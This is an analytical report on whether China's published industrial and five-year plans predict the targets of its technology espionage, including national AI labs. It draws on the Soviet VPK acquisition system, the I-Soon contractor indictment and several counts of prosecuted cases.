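# Do State Collection Priorities Predict the Targeting of National AI Labs?

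## What are collection priorities, and which plans are said to reveal them?

Economic espionage is the theft of commercial or scientific secrets for the benefit of a foreign state. Intelligence services do not announce what they intend to steal, but some governments publish plans naming the technologies they want to master, and China's are the most detailed. Many analysts hold that Chinese spies target those same technologies, and that the plans could therefore be used to predict the next victims. If they are right, a national AI lab can learn part of its own risk from a public document. National AI labs are companies or public bodies outside the United States and China that train large AI models and that their governments fund, own or rely on.

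On 31 March 2026 The Strategist, the commentary site of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank in Canberra, published *Wondering where China’s cyber effort will go next* (2026). Its headline puts the claim bluntly, ending with the advice to "just read the five-year plan". The article argues that China's plans show where Beijing means to concentrate effort and close capability gaps, meaning differences between what a state can make and the best that exists abroad. Hacking helps to close these gaps because stolen designs and process data shorten development. Earlier plans favoured aerospace, healthcare, advanced manufacturing and semiconductors, and intrusions in those sectors followed. For the current plan, the article lists semiconductors, advanced manufacturing, industrial software and the infrastructure that AI needs. It adds that export controls and dependence on foreign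 suppliers hold China back in these same fields, and that the combination makes them likely targets. This complicates the headline's claim, since shortages alone might explain the thefts.

The idea dates back to at least 2013, when the American security company Mandiant published a report on a Chinese hacking group that it called APT1. The report found that the group's victims matched industries China had identified as strategic, including four of the seven that the country's five-year plan singled out at the time. The legal-affairs site Lawfare reproduced this finding in *Mandiant Report on "APT1"*. John Demers, then head of the US Justice Department's National Security Division, made the same argument to a Senate committee in 2018. His testimony, *China's Non-Traditional Espionage Against the United States*, called the plan Made in China 2025 "as much roadmap to theft as it is guidance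 to innovate".

### Priorities, taskings and targets

A collection priority is a subject on which a state's leaders want its intelligence services to gather information. *NIPF* (2003), a note by the NSA, the American signals intelligence agency, describes the US system for setting these priorities, a matrix that links intelligence issues to specific places or organisations. Officials use the framework to decide what to collect and how to allocate resources, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *A New Policy on Setting Intelligence Priorities*. China publishes no such matrix, so anyone who reads its five-year plans to find its collection priorities is guessing at a secret list from a public one that other officials wrote for other purposes.

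A priority still has to reach someone who can act on it. The US directive, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *National Intelligence Priorities Framework*, covers both setting priorities and "translating them into action". The result is a tasking, a specific instruction to an intelligence service or contractor to obtain a named thing, which is far more detailed than any industrial plan. Demers gave an example from a 2018 criminal complaint, in which a Chinese intelligence officer asked a source in the US Army Reserve for background information on eight people the officer hoped to recruit, some of them engineers and scientists at defence contractors.

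Spies pursue a priority target because of what it holds, and they try again if they fail. Makers of jet engines have been targets of this kind. According to the indictments that Demers summarised, officers of the Jiangsu branch of China's Ministry of State Security, the civilian intelligence service, ran a team of hackers against at least a dozen companies, some of which had information on a turbofan engine for airliners. A Chinese state-owned aerospace company was trying to develop a comparable engine at the time. The officers also recruited two employees of one of the companies, who put malware on its network and warned their handlers when the police seemed to be closing in. Another officer of the same branch, Yanjun Xu, invited engine specialists to China to give what looked like university lectures, but the audience worked for the government. A US jury convicted him in 2021.

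An opportunistic target is an organisation that intruders breach because it is easy to reach, and whose value they consider only afterwards. Early in 2021 hackers, among them a Chinese group that Microsoft calls Hafnium, used newly found flaws in Microsoft's Exchange email software to break into tens of thousands of organisations, including small businesses and local governments. The intruders left back doors and could decide later which organisations to return to. A small firm's exposed mail server is enough to explain why it was breached, without reference to a five-year plan.

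Outside observers can find it hard to tell whether a group is following collection priorities or taking what it can get. Mandiant counted at least 17 new APT1 victims in ten industries in January 2011 alone. Targeting that many industries might reflect a long list of priorities or opportunism.

Which cases count as evidence also depends on the distinction between intrusion, or breaking in through a computer network, and insider theft by someone with legitimate access. The Strategist's claim concerns intrusion, while Demers had both in mind. His best-known insider case involved Micron, an American maker of the memory chips known as DRAM. By his account, China's government publicly made DRAM a national economic priority in 2016 and set up a company to mass-produce it. A Taiwanese competitor, UMC, then hired away three Micron employees, who, according to the indictment, took trade secrets worth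 up to $8.75 billion. UMC also partnered with a Chinese state-owned firm, Fujian Jinhua, to make the memory. The case matches declared policy very closely. UMC pleaded guilty to trade secret theft in 2020, but a US judge acquitted Fujian Jinhua in 2024.

The record of insider theft is also skewed toward cases with a link to the United States. Demers told the senators that his department could prosecute trade secret theft only if the defendant was American or some part of the act took place in the United States. A theft from a laboratory in Seoul or Paris may therefore never appear in the American court files that much of this debate relies on.

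The other distinction is between technology espionage and political espionage, which targets the plans and private communications of governments, armies, parties and dissidents. An industrial plan doesn't show which foreign ministries China wants to spy on, so a breach of a foreign ministry is not evidence against the claim. Some victims hold both kinds of secret. A telephone company, for example, has network designs that interest an equipment maker and call records that interest a counter-intelligence officer. The Strategist counts intrusions at telecommunications providers as support for its view because, it says, the hackers wanted technical data on 5G. If investigators cannot establish what the intruders took, the victim's industry alone is not enough to determine the motive.

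### The plans

China has issued five-year plans since 1953. *Backgrounder* (Casey and Koleski, 2011), a paper for the commission that advises the US Congress on economic and security relations with China, describes them as a way to align the economy with the leadership's goals and pass those goals down through the bureaucracy. Provinces, cities and ministries then draft their own plans under the national one. Demers counted more than 100 five-year, science and sectoral plans within a decade.

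The 12th Five-Year Plan (2011–2015) gave special support to seven "strategic emerging industries". According to the US-China Business Council's *China's Strategic Emerging Industries* (2012), the central government wanted them to supply 8% of gross domestic product by 2015 and 15% by 2020. The *National 13th Five-Year Plan for the Development of Strategic Emerging Industries* (2016), issued by the State Council, China's cabinet, extended the scheme to 2020. It set numerical goals for many of the industries and included an appendix that assigned each task to particular ministries.

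Made in China 2025 is a separate, ten-year programme for manufacturing, and the plan that accusers cite most. The State Council's *Made in China 2025* (2015) describes Chinese manufacturing as "large but not strong" and sets out to raise its competitiveness. The plan is fairly general, and the details are in a companion roadmap from the Chinese Academy of Engineering (2015), commonly called the Green Book. Blaugher, Gordon and Dagher-Margosian (2025), in a work also titled *Made in China 2025*, count over 250 specific targets in the Green Book. The government calls it non-binding, but Blaugher and colleagues treat it as semi-official because a vice premier endorsed it and the targets are so precise. An analyst who tests espionage cases against "Made in China 2025" will get different answers depending on which of the two documents they use.

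The National People's Congress adopted the 15th plan on 12 March 2026, according to *A graphic overview of China’s 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-30)* (2026) by the Communist Party's International Department (IDCPC). The English text in EUCLERA's *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)* lists emerging industries and "industries of the future" separately, and much of the rest also refers to AI.

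| Plan | Period | Industries on the list |
|---|---|---|
| 12th five-year plan, strategic emerging industries | 2011–2015 | next-generation information technology; biotechnology and drugs; high-end manufacturing; new materials; new energy; electric and other new-energy vehicles; energy saving and environmental protection |
| Made in China 2025 | 2015–2025 | next-generation information technology; machine tools and robotics; aviation and space equipment; offshore equipment and high-tech ships; advanced rail; new-energy vehicles; electrical equipment; agricultural machinery; new materials; biopharmaceuticals and medical devices |
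| 15th five-year plan, emerging industries | 2026–2030 | next-generation information technology; new energy; new materials; intelligent new-energy vehicles; robotics; biopharmaceuticals; high-end equipment; aerospace |
| 15th five-year plan, industries of the future | 2026–2030 | quantum technology; biomanufacturing; hydrogen and nuclear fusion; brain-computer interfaces; AI in robots and other machines; 6G |

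The lists overlap heavily from one plan to the next, and together they cover much of modern industry. The 15th plan also has a separate list of "key core technologies" in which China wants decisive breakthroughs: integrated circuits, machine tools, high-end instruments, basic software, advanced materials and biomanufacturing. This list is shorter and deals with weak links in China's supply chains, so it is probably the better guide to what China lacks.

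Russia and North Korea publish nothing comparable in scope. Analysts instead infer Russia's priorities from what sanctions have cut off, such as chips and machine tools for the arms industry. They infer North Korea's from the weapons Kim Jong Un called for at the January 2021 party congress and from the state's need for foreign currency.

### What the plans do at home

These documents address Chinese officials, bankers and managers. Casey and Koleski explain that some targets are binding, and local officials must meet them to advance in their careers, while others are expectations that the market should fulfil with government help. Under the 15th plan, as translated by EUCLERA, central government funds go first to the plan's major tasks and projects, and state bodies are to buy more products of domestic innovation. Blaugher and colleagues list the tools behind Made in China 2025 as subsidies,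 tax breaks, state investment funds, government purchasing, barriers to market entry and forced technology transfer, in which foreign firms must hand over know-how as a condition of doing business.

Market share is the usual measure of success. Under the roadmap, Chinese firms were to supply half of the domestic chip market by 2020, but they supplied 16.6%. Blaugher and colleagues judge that China broadly met its goals in about half of the ten sectors.

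None of these plans calls for espionage. The 15th plan promises "unconventional measures" for breakthroughs in key core technologies, a phrase that could suggest espionage, but the passage goes on to discuss prizes, open competitions for research projects and the assignment of scientists. Made in China 2025 encourages firms to buy foreign companies, open research centres overseas and recruit specialists, all of which can be legal. Demers himself warned that a state can often buy what it can steal. He based his case for a "roadmap to theft" on the resemblance between the plan and the prosecutions. For some thefts, he conceded that the department could not prove government direction in court, and he pointed instead to their "perfect consonance" with Chinese economic policy. A plan is therefore decent evidence of what China wants, but its text does not show whether China will steal it, buy it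 or develop it at home.

The published labels also do not match the priorities exactly. Mischer (2025) recounts in *Made in China 2025* that the plan began as a way to avoid the "middle-income trap", in which growth stalls before a country becomes rich. After American restrictions on the technology companies Huawei and ZTE, self-reliance became the overriding aim. Complaints from Washington and Brussels led Beijing to drop the slogan from public discourse within a few years, but the project continued, so an analyst who watched only for the name would have wrongly concluded that the priority had lapsed.

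### Three meanings of "predict"

The claim that plans predict espionage can mean that they predict which sectors spies will target, which organisations within a sector, or when. People who make the claim often switch between these meanings without saying so, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

Sectors are the easiest to predict. A plan that names semiconductors predicts targeting at this level if chip companies suffer more theft than they would have without the plan. The Strategist's article mostly makes this kind of prediction, about where pressure is "most likely to build". Such a forecast applies equally to every chip company, from the market leader to a supplier of packaging film.

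To predict which organisation will be targeted, a reader has to know who holds what China lacks. Sometimes the plan is specific enough to help. The 15th plan calls for testing and use of the CJ-1000A, an engine for China's C919 airliner, and only a few companies make engines of that class. Micron was in a similar position, with 20 to 25% of the world DRAM market by Demers's figures. In both cases, the plan gives only a starting point, and the reader has to know the industry to identify the company. The plan hardly helps narrow down the likely targets in sectors where dozens of firms hold something useful, such as new materials or industrial software.

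Whether plans predict the timing of thefts is even harder to judge, because each plan covers five years and many of its entries have been on one list or another since 2010. A theft in almost any year will therefore come after a plan that names the sector. New entries are more informative. Ben Murphy, a specialist in translating Chinese policy documents, notes in DigiChina's *Forum* (2026) that the 14th plan mentioned commercial spaceflight only once, in passing, whereas the 15th makes it one of ten new industries to develop. If plans predict timing, private rocket and satellite companies abroad should face more attempted thefts from 2026 than before. If the attempts were already frequent by 2025, the plan came too late to serve as a warning.

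## How does a state's need become an order to its spies?

The fullest record of how a government turns its shortages into orders to its spies comes from the Soviet Union, whose Military-Industrial Commission (VPK in Russian) ran a standing programme to obtain Western technology for weapons makers. Most of what outsiders know about the programme comes from a white paper by the US Office of the Secretary of Defense, *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology* (1985). The white paper names no author, but Gates (1985), in *Letter to (Sanitized) from Robert M. Gates*, hinted that his own agency, the CIA, had written it when he remarked that recipients might "find the graphics and style familiar".

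### The Soviet shopping list

The cycle began in the design bureaus of twelve industries, including aviation, electronics, shipbuilding, chemicals and nuclear weapons. When a bureau wanted a Western document or piece of equipment, its ministry passed the request up to the VPK. Nine of the twelve ministers were full members of the commission, so the people who wanted the technology also controlled the list of what to collect. The commission turned requests into formal "requirements" with priority codes and spending limits. It set aside about half a billion roubles a year for them, roughly $1.4 billion at 1980 purchasing power.

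The VPK then distributed the requirements among the KGB (civilian intelligence), the GRU (military intelligence) and the intelligence services of Eastern Europe. At least four other Soviet bodies took part, including the Ministry of Foreign Trade and the Academy of Sciences. An office called the Technical Center was the clearing house for requirements, reports and incoming material, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Moscow's Technology Parasites* (1984). The ministries evaluated what they received, and each year the VPK compiled an account of the requirements met and the roubles saved. It sent this to the head of the government, the party's Central Committee and the headquarters of the collecting agencies, so the agencies could see how well they were doing.

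The requirements were specific. One given to the KGB in the mid-1970s was for technical documentation on models 145, 158 and 168 of the IBM 370 computer, no older than 1974, and listed IBM as the source. Another, on behalf of three ministries, was for a digital memory for cruise missiles. It was rated "most critical" and had a budget of up to 170,000 roubles. Some requirements named the people who had the item. The programme also identified at least 35 scientific conferences as places to collect specific data.

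Such a list differs from a ranking of companies by size. The Office of the Secretary of Defense compared how the 100 biggest US defence contractors of 1983 ranked by contract value with how they ranked by mentions in Soviet requirements. Du Pont, a chemical company, was 80th by contract value but tenth by mentions. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology was 71st and 13th, while Tenneco was eighth and 31st. The ranking by mentions is approximate because it is based on selected periods, but it suggests that the Soviets cared less about a contractor's size than about whether it had something their engineers lacked.

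In the early 1980s the VPK issued more than 3,500 requirements a year. Collectors fully or partly met about a third of them and kept pursuing the rest, which made the holders of the missing items priority targets. Between 1976 and 1980 collectors fully met just over 3,500 requirements. Soviet evaluators judged only 5 to 10% of these to be among the most significant for military research, or about 35 to 70 a year.

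The intelligence services, including those of Eastern Europe, met 60 to 70% of the fulfilled requirements and about 90% of the most significant ones. The Academy of Sciences and two state committees, which worked mostly in the open, met about 20% of the total but only 5% of the most significant. The GRU probably met two to ten times as many requirements as the KGB for five important defence ministries. The white paper attributes this partly to the GRU's scientific background and clearer understanding of what the customer wanted.

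These figures need some caution because Soviet managers had reason to exaggerate their success, and the American officials who published the numbers wanted tighter export controls. A year earlier, Air & Space Forces Magazine had reported that the KGB and GRU accounted for about 70% of the most significant military items. The later figure of 90% includes the East European services, which may explain some of the difference. Both estimates support the finding that the Soviet Union relied on spies most heavily for the items it valued most.

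A foreigner who read Soviet economic plans might have guessed that electronics was a weak spot, and about half of the requirements met from 1976 to 1980 were for the electronics and communications industries. But that guess would not have identified the particular Fairchild memory-chip tester that the Soviets obtained and copied, saving several hundred man-years of work. The requirements were secret. According to the white paper, the United States and its allies obtained the information "directly", and historians usually credit Vladimir Vetrov, a KGB officer who passed thousands of pages to French intelligence in 1981 and 1982. The IBM requirement was about ten years old by the time it appeared in print.

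### China's provinces, soldiers and state firms

Outsiders know of no single Chinese body that does what the VPK did, but China has kept a secret acquisition list before. The Jamestown Foundation's *The Shapeshifting Evolution of Chinese Technology Acquisition* reports that China's twelve-year science plan of 1956 had a classified annex, and that the plan and annex together dealt with smuggling technology for the defence industry. If the current plans have similar annexes, nobody has published them.

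The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission judged in *China's Cyber Capabilities* (2022) that the Ministry of State Security conducts most of China's cyberespionage abroad. Much of the work happens far from the ministry's Beijing headquarters. The National Interest's *Everything We Know about China's Secretive State Security Bureau* (2017) describes 31 major provincial and municipal units that are "almost like little intelligence services" and often have wide latitude. In *State security departments*, Joske (2023) traced how the first 14 provincial agencies formed and found that they have their own origins, cultures, networks and priorities.

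The Jiangsu branch that pursued the jet-engine makers is one of these offices. *From Outside Assaults to Insider Threats*, an overview by the Washington think tank ITIF, describes others. Hainan's department directed hackers to target defence contractors, an airline and an aircraft servicing company, and recruited some of its hackers and linguists through universities. In July 2025 Italy arrested Xu Zewei, who had worked for a private company in Shanghai while taking hacking instructions from the city's state security bureau. Local offices thus carry out national goals, and they may favour the industries they know, the informants they already have or a nearby manufacturer that asks for help.

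Beijing may be tightening its control over the ministry's local bureaus. The Jamestown Foundation's *The Power Vertical* reports signs that the relationship between the ministry and these bureaus is changing. According to the report, whoever appoints a bureau chief also controls the budget and decides whether the chief gains more by pleasing local or central leaders. The ministry also very likely supplies the bureaus with tools. *BIETA* (Thorne, 2025) concludes that a Beijing research institute is almost certainly affiliated with the ministry and provides technology that supports provincial operations, such as ways to hide messages inside ordinary files. Bureaus could share tools and still choose their own targets. Central control over careers would matter more because it would give provincial chiefs a reason to follow national priorities, which would make the plans a better guide to what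 they do.

Military units have a different brief. In *China's Capabilities for State-Sponsored Cyber Espionage*, her testimony to a congressional commission, Mandiant's Kelli Vanderlee (2022) reported that hacking groups tied to the army's regional theatre commands appear to concentrate on countries in their own command's region. Groups tied to the Ministry of State Security have a much wider range of targets, including in Europe and the Americas. A military unit could therefore target a technology company in a neighbouring country because of its location, regardless of what the five-year plan includes.

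State-owned companies benefit from some of the thefts, and their needs can be narrow and brief. In 2014 US prosecutors charged five officers of the military unit behind APT1. According to ITIF, the hackers' targets included technology from the nuclear company Westinghouse and Alcoa's internal discussions about a partnership with a Chinese state firm. They also targeted the solar-panel maker SolarWorld's communications with lawyers about Chinese dumping, the sale of goods abroad at unfairly low prices. *Here to stay*, a study by the Berlin-based China institute MERICS, describes the breaches of SolarWorld and U.S. Steel as support for state enterprises in trade negotiations. The 12th five-year plan listed new energy, so an analyst who sorts victims by industry would count SolarWorld as a target the plan predicted, although a lawsuit explains the theft of its legal correspondence at least as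 well.

### Wish lists and chokepoints

China does have one system that resembles the first half of the VPK's cycle, and outsiders can read some of its output. *China's Foreign Technology Wish List* (Fedasiuk, Weinstein and Puglisi, 2021) studied the science and technology diplomats whom China's Ministry of Science and Technology posts to embassies and consulates in 52 countries. The ministry asks Chinese companies and institutes to fill in "partner search forms" that specify the technical achievements they need. It passes these needs to the diplomats, who look for foreign organisations that can meet them and might be willing to share. The diplomats' recommendations appear in a monthly bulletin of "international technological cooperation opportunities". Diplomats also help arrange events where Chinese investors negotiate with foreign firms.

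The bulletins from 2015 to 2020 contained 642 projects from 335 organisations and individuals in 37 countries. Fedasiuk and colleagues sorted the projects by hand into the ten sectors of Made in China 2025. About seven in eight fitted, as expected, because the diplomats' job includes carrying out that plan and its sectors are broad. Many of the rest concerned water treatment or air purification. Nobody could have worked out the specific entries from the plan alone. They included an Israeli maker of laser sensors for self-driving vehicles, a Belgian supplier of chip-making equipment and an Irish company with a biodegradable coffee cup.

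The researchers found AI-related keywords in 171 of the 642 projects, or 27%. Among the projects whose host institution they could identify, about 15% came from government-sponsored laboratories, including South Korea's Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute. Of these laboratory projects, 41% involved AI, machine learning or "intelligent" systems. Fewer than 12% of all the projects came from the United States, while more than 70% came from its allies.

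It is less clear how often the diplomats got what they wanted. The researchers checked 30 randomly chosen companies and counted 14 that had formed a Chinese partnership or otherwise exposed their intellectual property. Some of this evidence is weak. They counted one company because it attended a conference in Chengdu, and a Chinese buyer had acquired another five days before the diplomats filed their report on it.

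A more basic problem with using the bulletin as a guide to espionage is that it lists organisations the diplomats thought might cooperate, and China has less reason to steal from a firm that is willing to sell. The search forms could be a better guide, because they record a need whether or not a seller exists. In the Soviet system, the Academy of Sciences and the state committees sometimes shared a requirement with the KGB. It is unknown whether Chinese officials pass their unfilled requests to the Ministry of State Security.

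Another kind of list covers technologies for which China depends on foreign suppliers. Chinese policy documents often complain that others control "key and core technologies", but they rarely specify which technologies or who controls them, according to CSET, the Georgetown University research centre that also published the wish-list study. An exception was a 2018 series of articles in *Science and Technology Daily*, a state-run newspaper, which discussed what would happen if named foreign suppliers stopped selling to China. CSET's *Summary of Chokepoints* lists the 35 "chokepoint" technologies in the series, which China imported from the United States, Japan and Europe. Dependence was most acute for high-end electronic components and special steel alloys, where one company or a handful dominated the market. A reader could use such an article to draw up a short list of possible targets.

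CSET's director, Murdick (2022), treated the series as a guide to Chinese intentions. In *Countering the People's Republic of China's Economic and Technological Plan for Dominance*, he gave the Senate the full list and testified that China was using "every means available" to close its gaps. But journalists compiled the list in 2018. The following April, a state science foundation began funding a team of experts to work on the problem, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Chokepoint Consortium*, so officials have presumably had more recent advice.

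The series also showed that Beijing might badly want a Chinese version of a part that Chinese manufacturers are content to import. CSET noted that Chinese firms, including state-owned ones, often prefer a proven foreign component to a domestic substitute because they put their brands and profits first. In the VPK's system, the request for an item came from a design bureau that expected to use it, whereas a Chinese officer who works from a national list of shortages may steal a design that no factory has asked for.

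### Break-ins to order and on speculation

Private contractors such as I-Soon carry out much of the hacking. In February 2024 an unknown person posted hundreds of I-Soon's internal files online, including chat logs, contracts and records of victims. In March 2025 US prosecutors unsealed charges against eight I-Soon employees and two officers of China's Ministry of Public Security, the national police. The indictment, *United States of America v. Wu Haibo*, alleges that the company worked with at least 43 police and Ministry of State Security bureaus, which sometimes acted independently of one another. I-Soon charged the bureaus between about $10,000 and $75,000 for each email inbox it broke into, and more to analyze the contents.

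I-Soon did some of its work at the request of police officers. In December 2016 Wang Liyu, an officer in Chengdu, directed an attack on the website of a New York newspaper opposed to the Communist Party, and I-Soon's staff took the site offline for a time. The following September another officer, Sheng Jing, wanted help finding dissidents inside China. I-Soon used data it had stolen in an earlier breach of the newspaper's site to compile a spreadsheet of the internet addresses in China from which people had visited the site, and sold it to the police.

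In other cases I-Soon broke in first and looked for a buyer afterwards. Before 2022 its employees got into the email server of an American religious organisation with millions of members. They did so again in 2022 and 2023, reached about 200 email accounts and tried to sell that access to state security and the police. At least one agency then showed interest and gave further direction. The tasking came after the intrusion, so even a complete set of the agency's earlier orders might not have included the organisation's name.

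The share of I-Soon's break-ins that nobody had ordered is unknown. The Justice Department's press statement and The Record's news report describe the 43 bureaus as the market for the company's speculative hacking, while the indictment describes them only as its government customers. Neither account gives a figure.

Most of the victims in the indictment were political, such as dissidents, churches, newspapers and government departments, although Fortune (2025) also mentions a research university. We therefore learn more from the company's records about political espionage than about technology theft. Other cases suggest that technology thieves work in much the same way. Vanderlee described two freelancers who, according to US prosecutors, hacked for personal gain while state security officers in Guangdong tolerated and helped them. Their interests ranged from COVID-19 vaccines and defence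 to construction and entertainment. The FBI's *Beijing Leveraging Freelance Hackers and Information Security Companies to Compromise Computer Networks* (2025) quotes the hacker Yin KeCheng telling an associate in 2013 that he wanted to "break into a big target". He hoped to earn enough from the stolen data to buy a car.

Kozy (2022) told the same congressional commission that the Ministry of State Security ignores contractors' crimes for profit in exchange for intelligence on the subjects it prioritizes. MERICS reports a similar arrangement but adds that periodic crackdowns have made private crime riskier and that the government now firmly controls its hackers. Even so, MERICS suspects that the ministry has less control over some groups than it would like.

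A state's published plans could influence even hackers who work for profit and have never received a tasking. A contractor who breaks in on speculation has to guess what officials will pay for, and the plans are one clue. But I-Soon had dozens of possible customers and needed only one to want a given inbox, so a target could be worth hacking even if it mattered little to anyone in Beijing.

Ease of access further distorts the choice of targets. Vanderlee identified at least five Chinese groups that exploited the Microsoft Exchange flaws in 2021. Three appeared to pick their victims carefully, while others scanned the internet and broke into servers in almost every industry and region. In early 2020 another group, APT41, used flaws in products from Citrix, Cisco and Zoho against more than 75 of Mandiant's customers in 20 countries. Vanderlee considered that campaign targeted because the hackers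 used their Cisco exploits only against Cisco equipment. That suggests they had a list of vulnerable devices, but it doesn't show that they chose victims for the secrets they held.

Hackers break into some victims only to reach others. The group APT10 broke into companies that manage other firms' computer systems and used those companies' connections to reach their clients. A tally of victims by industry might count such a company as a technology target even if the hackers had no interest in its own work. Good defences also affect which attacks succeed. In 2018 a former I-Soon employee sent fraudulent emails to about 63 accounts at the US Department of Commerce and its trade agency. The attempt failed, partly because the agency required a second proof of identity at login.

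### Which list would predict best?

The most useful document would be a current list of taskings like the VPK's, because it would name each item, its likely holder and the agency assigned to get it. The list would still predict attempts better than successful thefts. If every Soviet requirement had stayed on the list with the same one-in-three chance of success each year, about 70% would have been met within three years. In practice, the agencies probably obtained the easier items first. The list would also miss anything a contractor stole without a tasking in the hope of selling it.

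A company or laboratory can't normally read such a list. The VPK's requirements became public through a spy and I-Soon's files through a leak, in both cases years after many of the operations. A friendly intelligence service may learn of a tasking in time to warn the target, but that depends on its sources and its willingness to reveal what it knows.

Of the documents outsiders have seen, the partner search forms come closest to a Soviet requirement, because the organisation that needs the technology describes it. The chokepoint articles are less precise about the user but good at identifying foreign suppliers. A five-year plan is more current and authoritative than either, but it omits most of the detail a spy would need. This ranking is based on how specific the documents are, because there is little evidence of how well they predict espionage. Fedasiuk and colleagues followed up their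 30 companies by looking for deals and other exposure to Chinese partners. Comparing all 335 names in the bulletins with known victims of espionage would be a more direct test.

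## Do the known targets of Chinese espionage match China's plans?

Most known Chinese thefts of technology fall in sectors that China's plans list. The largest count comparing cases with plans found that nearly three quarters of the cases matched, and by 2019 American prosecutors had brought charges in at least eight of the ten sectors of Made in China 2025. But researchers measured different things, with some counting victims or criminal cases and others only checking how many of a plan's sectors had at least one victim. Nearly all relied on American records. Some of China's spying also has nothing to do with industry.

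### Sectors with at least one victim

The oldest tally is in Mandiant's *APT1*, a 2013 report on a single Chinese hacking group. Mandiant investigates break-ins for the organisations affected, and by early 2013 it had traced attacks on 141 organisations to this group, the earliest in 2006. It sorted the victims into 20 industries using Hoover's, a commercial directory of companies, and, where known, what the hackers had stolen. From this, it matched the victims to at least four of the seven industries in the 12th five-year plan, but it did not say which four.

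Information technology and aerospace top the ranking, and both fit the plan if aerospace counts as high-end manufacturing. Government bodies come next. Further down are law firms, banks, media companies and mines, which don't fit any of the seven industries. Mandiant concluded that the group "does not target industries systematically" and more likely steals from an enormous range of them all the time. It also believed that any organisation in an industry related to China's strategic priorities was a potential target. Both statements can be true if the group breaks in almost everywhere, but then a plan would explain little about its choices. The earliest break-ins also came five years before the 12th plan took effect.

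The hackers took blueprints and test results, but also price lists, negotiating positions and executives' emails. Starting in 2008, they spent two and a half years reading the email of executives at a company in a wholesale industry. During that time, according to press reports, China negotiated a double-digit cut in the price of one of the company's main commodities. Mandiant acknowledged that this might be a coincidence. If it wasn't, the hackers were helping China get a better price, which has little to do with mastering a technology. Investigators often could not tell how much data the hackers had taken, because the hackers deleted the archives they had made and the victims kept few records.

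The sample also covers a narrow range of countries. The United States accounted for 115 of the victims, and 87% of all victims had their headquarters in countries where English is the native language. Mandiant linked this to the army unit behind the group, which required many of its staff to know English. The pattern may reflect one unit's language skills more than China's priorities, and other units may have concentrated on Japan or France. Mandiant was tracking more than 20 Chinese groups at the time and believed it had seen only a small fraction of what this group did.

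The Justice Department first supported its claim that thefts correspond to Made in China 2025 with examples rather than a count. *Statement of John C Demers* (Demers, 2018), his written Senate testimony, lists underwater drones, self-driving vehicles, satellite navigation for farming, steel, nuclear and solar power, chemical compounds and corn seeds. A few of these fit the plan only loosely. Steel is on it only if it counts as a new material. Corn seeds fit because Demers called the plan's tenth sector "biotechnology", but the plan specifies biopharmaceuticals and medical devices.

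Some of the thefts are also older than Made in China 2025, which China issued in May 2015. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) lists the theft of seeds from DuPont and Monsanto under 2013 and the theft of parts for underwater vehicles under early 2014. The steel, nuclear and solar examples probably refer to the army hackers whom prosecutors charged in May 2014. These thefts may well have served longstanding Chinese aims, but the plan can't have prompted them.

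In April 2019 Adam Hickey, one of Demers's deputies, told a conference on foreign investment that since 2015 the department had charged Chinese people and companies with trade secret theft "implicating at least eight of the ten sectors" (*Deputy Assistant Attorney General Adam S. Hickey of the National Security Division*). He did not list the eight. When The Washington Times (2020) repeated the figure, it named six: information technology, robotics, aerospace, maritime equipment, power transmission and agricultural machinery. The charges must therefore have involved at least two of the remaining four sectors (rail, clean-energy vehicles, new materials and biotechnology).

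This test is easy to meet, because a sector needs only one case to count and one case can cover several sectors. In the same speech, Hickey described the charges against two members of APT10, a group that broke into companies that manage other firms' computers. Its targets included aviation, maritime technology, factory automation, computer processors and biotechnology, so this one group targeted at least half of the plan's sectors. It also targeted banking, packaging, mining and oil, which are not in the plan. Hickey didn't say what share of all thefts fell within the eight sectors, so the count can't show that spies favoured them.

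Prosecutors also choose where to look. Hickey said that when the Attorney General makes a type of case a priority, it affects which cases the department opens. A senior official told The Washington Times that the department had needed to "start with China's industrial policy". Investigators who begin with the plan's sectors will find more thefts there. The department launched its China Initiative, which formalised this approach, only in November 2018, so this focus probably affected Hickey's count less than later ones.

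Other accounts list sectors without counting cases. In testimony for the same hearing as Demers's, CNAS (2018), a Washington think tank, named cloud computing, AI, robotics, biotechnology and energy among the sectors that suspected Chinese hackers had targeted in 2017 and 2018. It described these technologies as central to Made in China 2025. AI is not one of the plan's ten sectors, so it matches the plan only if it is counted under next-generation information technology, which is. In November 2025, ITIF similarly said that American companies' research often concerns fields where China wants capabilities of its own.

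### Counting the cases

In *The 5 Faces Of Chinese Espionage* (2020), Nicholas Eftimiades, a retired American intelligence officer, compared 595 individual cases with China's plans. He reported that 435 of them, or 73%, targeted technologies or information that Chinese policy documents identify as objectives. Aerospace accounted for 116 of the 595 and information technology for 113. He called the correlation strong, but he gave a share of cases, not a statistical measure of correlation.

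His definition of espionage is broad. *Uncovering Chinese Espionage in the US*, his 2018 article in The Diplomat on his first 274 cases, covers four kinds of crime: spying on governments, stealing trade secrets for a foreign beneficiary, working as an undeclared foreign agent, and illegally exporting weapons or dual-use (civilian and military) goods. Illegal exports made up 54% of the cases, trade secret theft 23.5% and traditional spying 18%.

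More than half of those early cases therefore involved someone trying to send a controlled item, such as an anti-tank missile, to China. American export rules determine which shipments are crimes, and they concentrate on technologies with military value. Cases of this kind will tend to match Chinese plans simply because both governments consider the same technologies important.

Eftimiades described his method at a briefing for foreign journalists in New York in November 2019, when he had about 475 cases. According to the transcript in China Watch Canada's *Implications of Chinese Intellectual Property Violations on Developing Telecommunications Infrastructure* (2019), he listed the specific technologies in two Chinese documents, Made in China 2025 and a roadmap for space science to 2050, and compared them with the technologies stolen in each case. He saw "extraordinary bunching" of the cases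 around China's declared goals. Matching by technology is stricter than matching by industry because stealing an aerospace company's payroll, for example, wouldn't count as a match.

The set of documents grew along with the set of cases. He used only Made in China 2025 in 2018, two documents in 2019, and those two plus the 13th five-year plan for the 2020 figure. Each addition could raise the number of matches but not lower it. His article does not show how many of the 435 cases matched each document or how he treated borderline cases.

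Grey Dynamics' *Made in China* gives a lower figure, quoting Eftimiades's book as stating that goals in Made in China 2025 were the targets of "more than half" of China's economic espionage worldwide. This is compatible with 73%, because the lower figure covers one plan and only economic espionage, while 73% covers three sets of documents and every kind of case. The lower figure is the better measure of how well Made in China 2025 alone matches the known targets.

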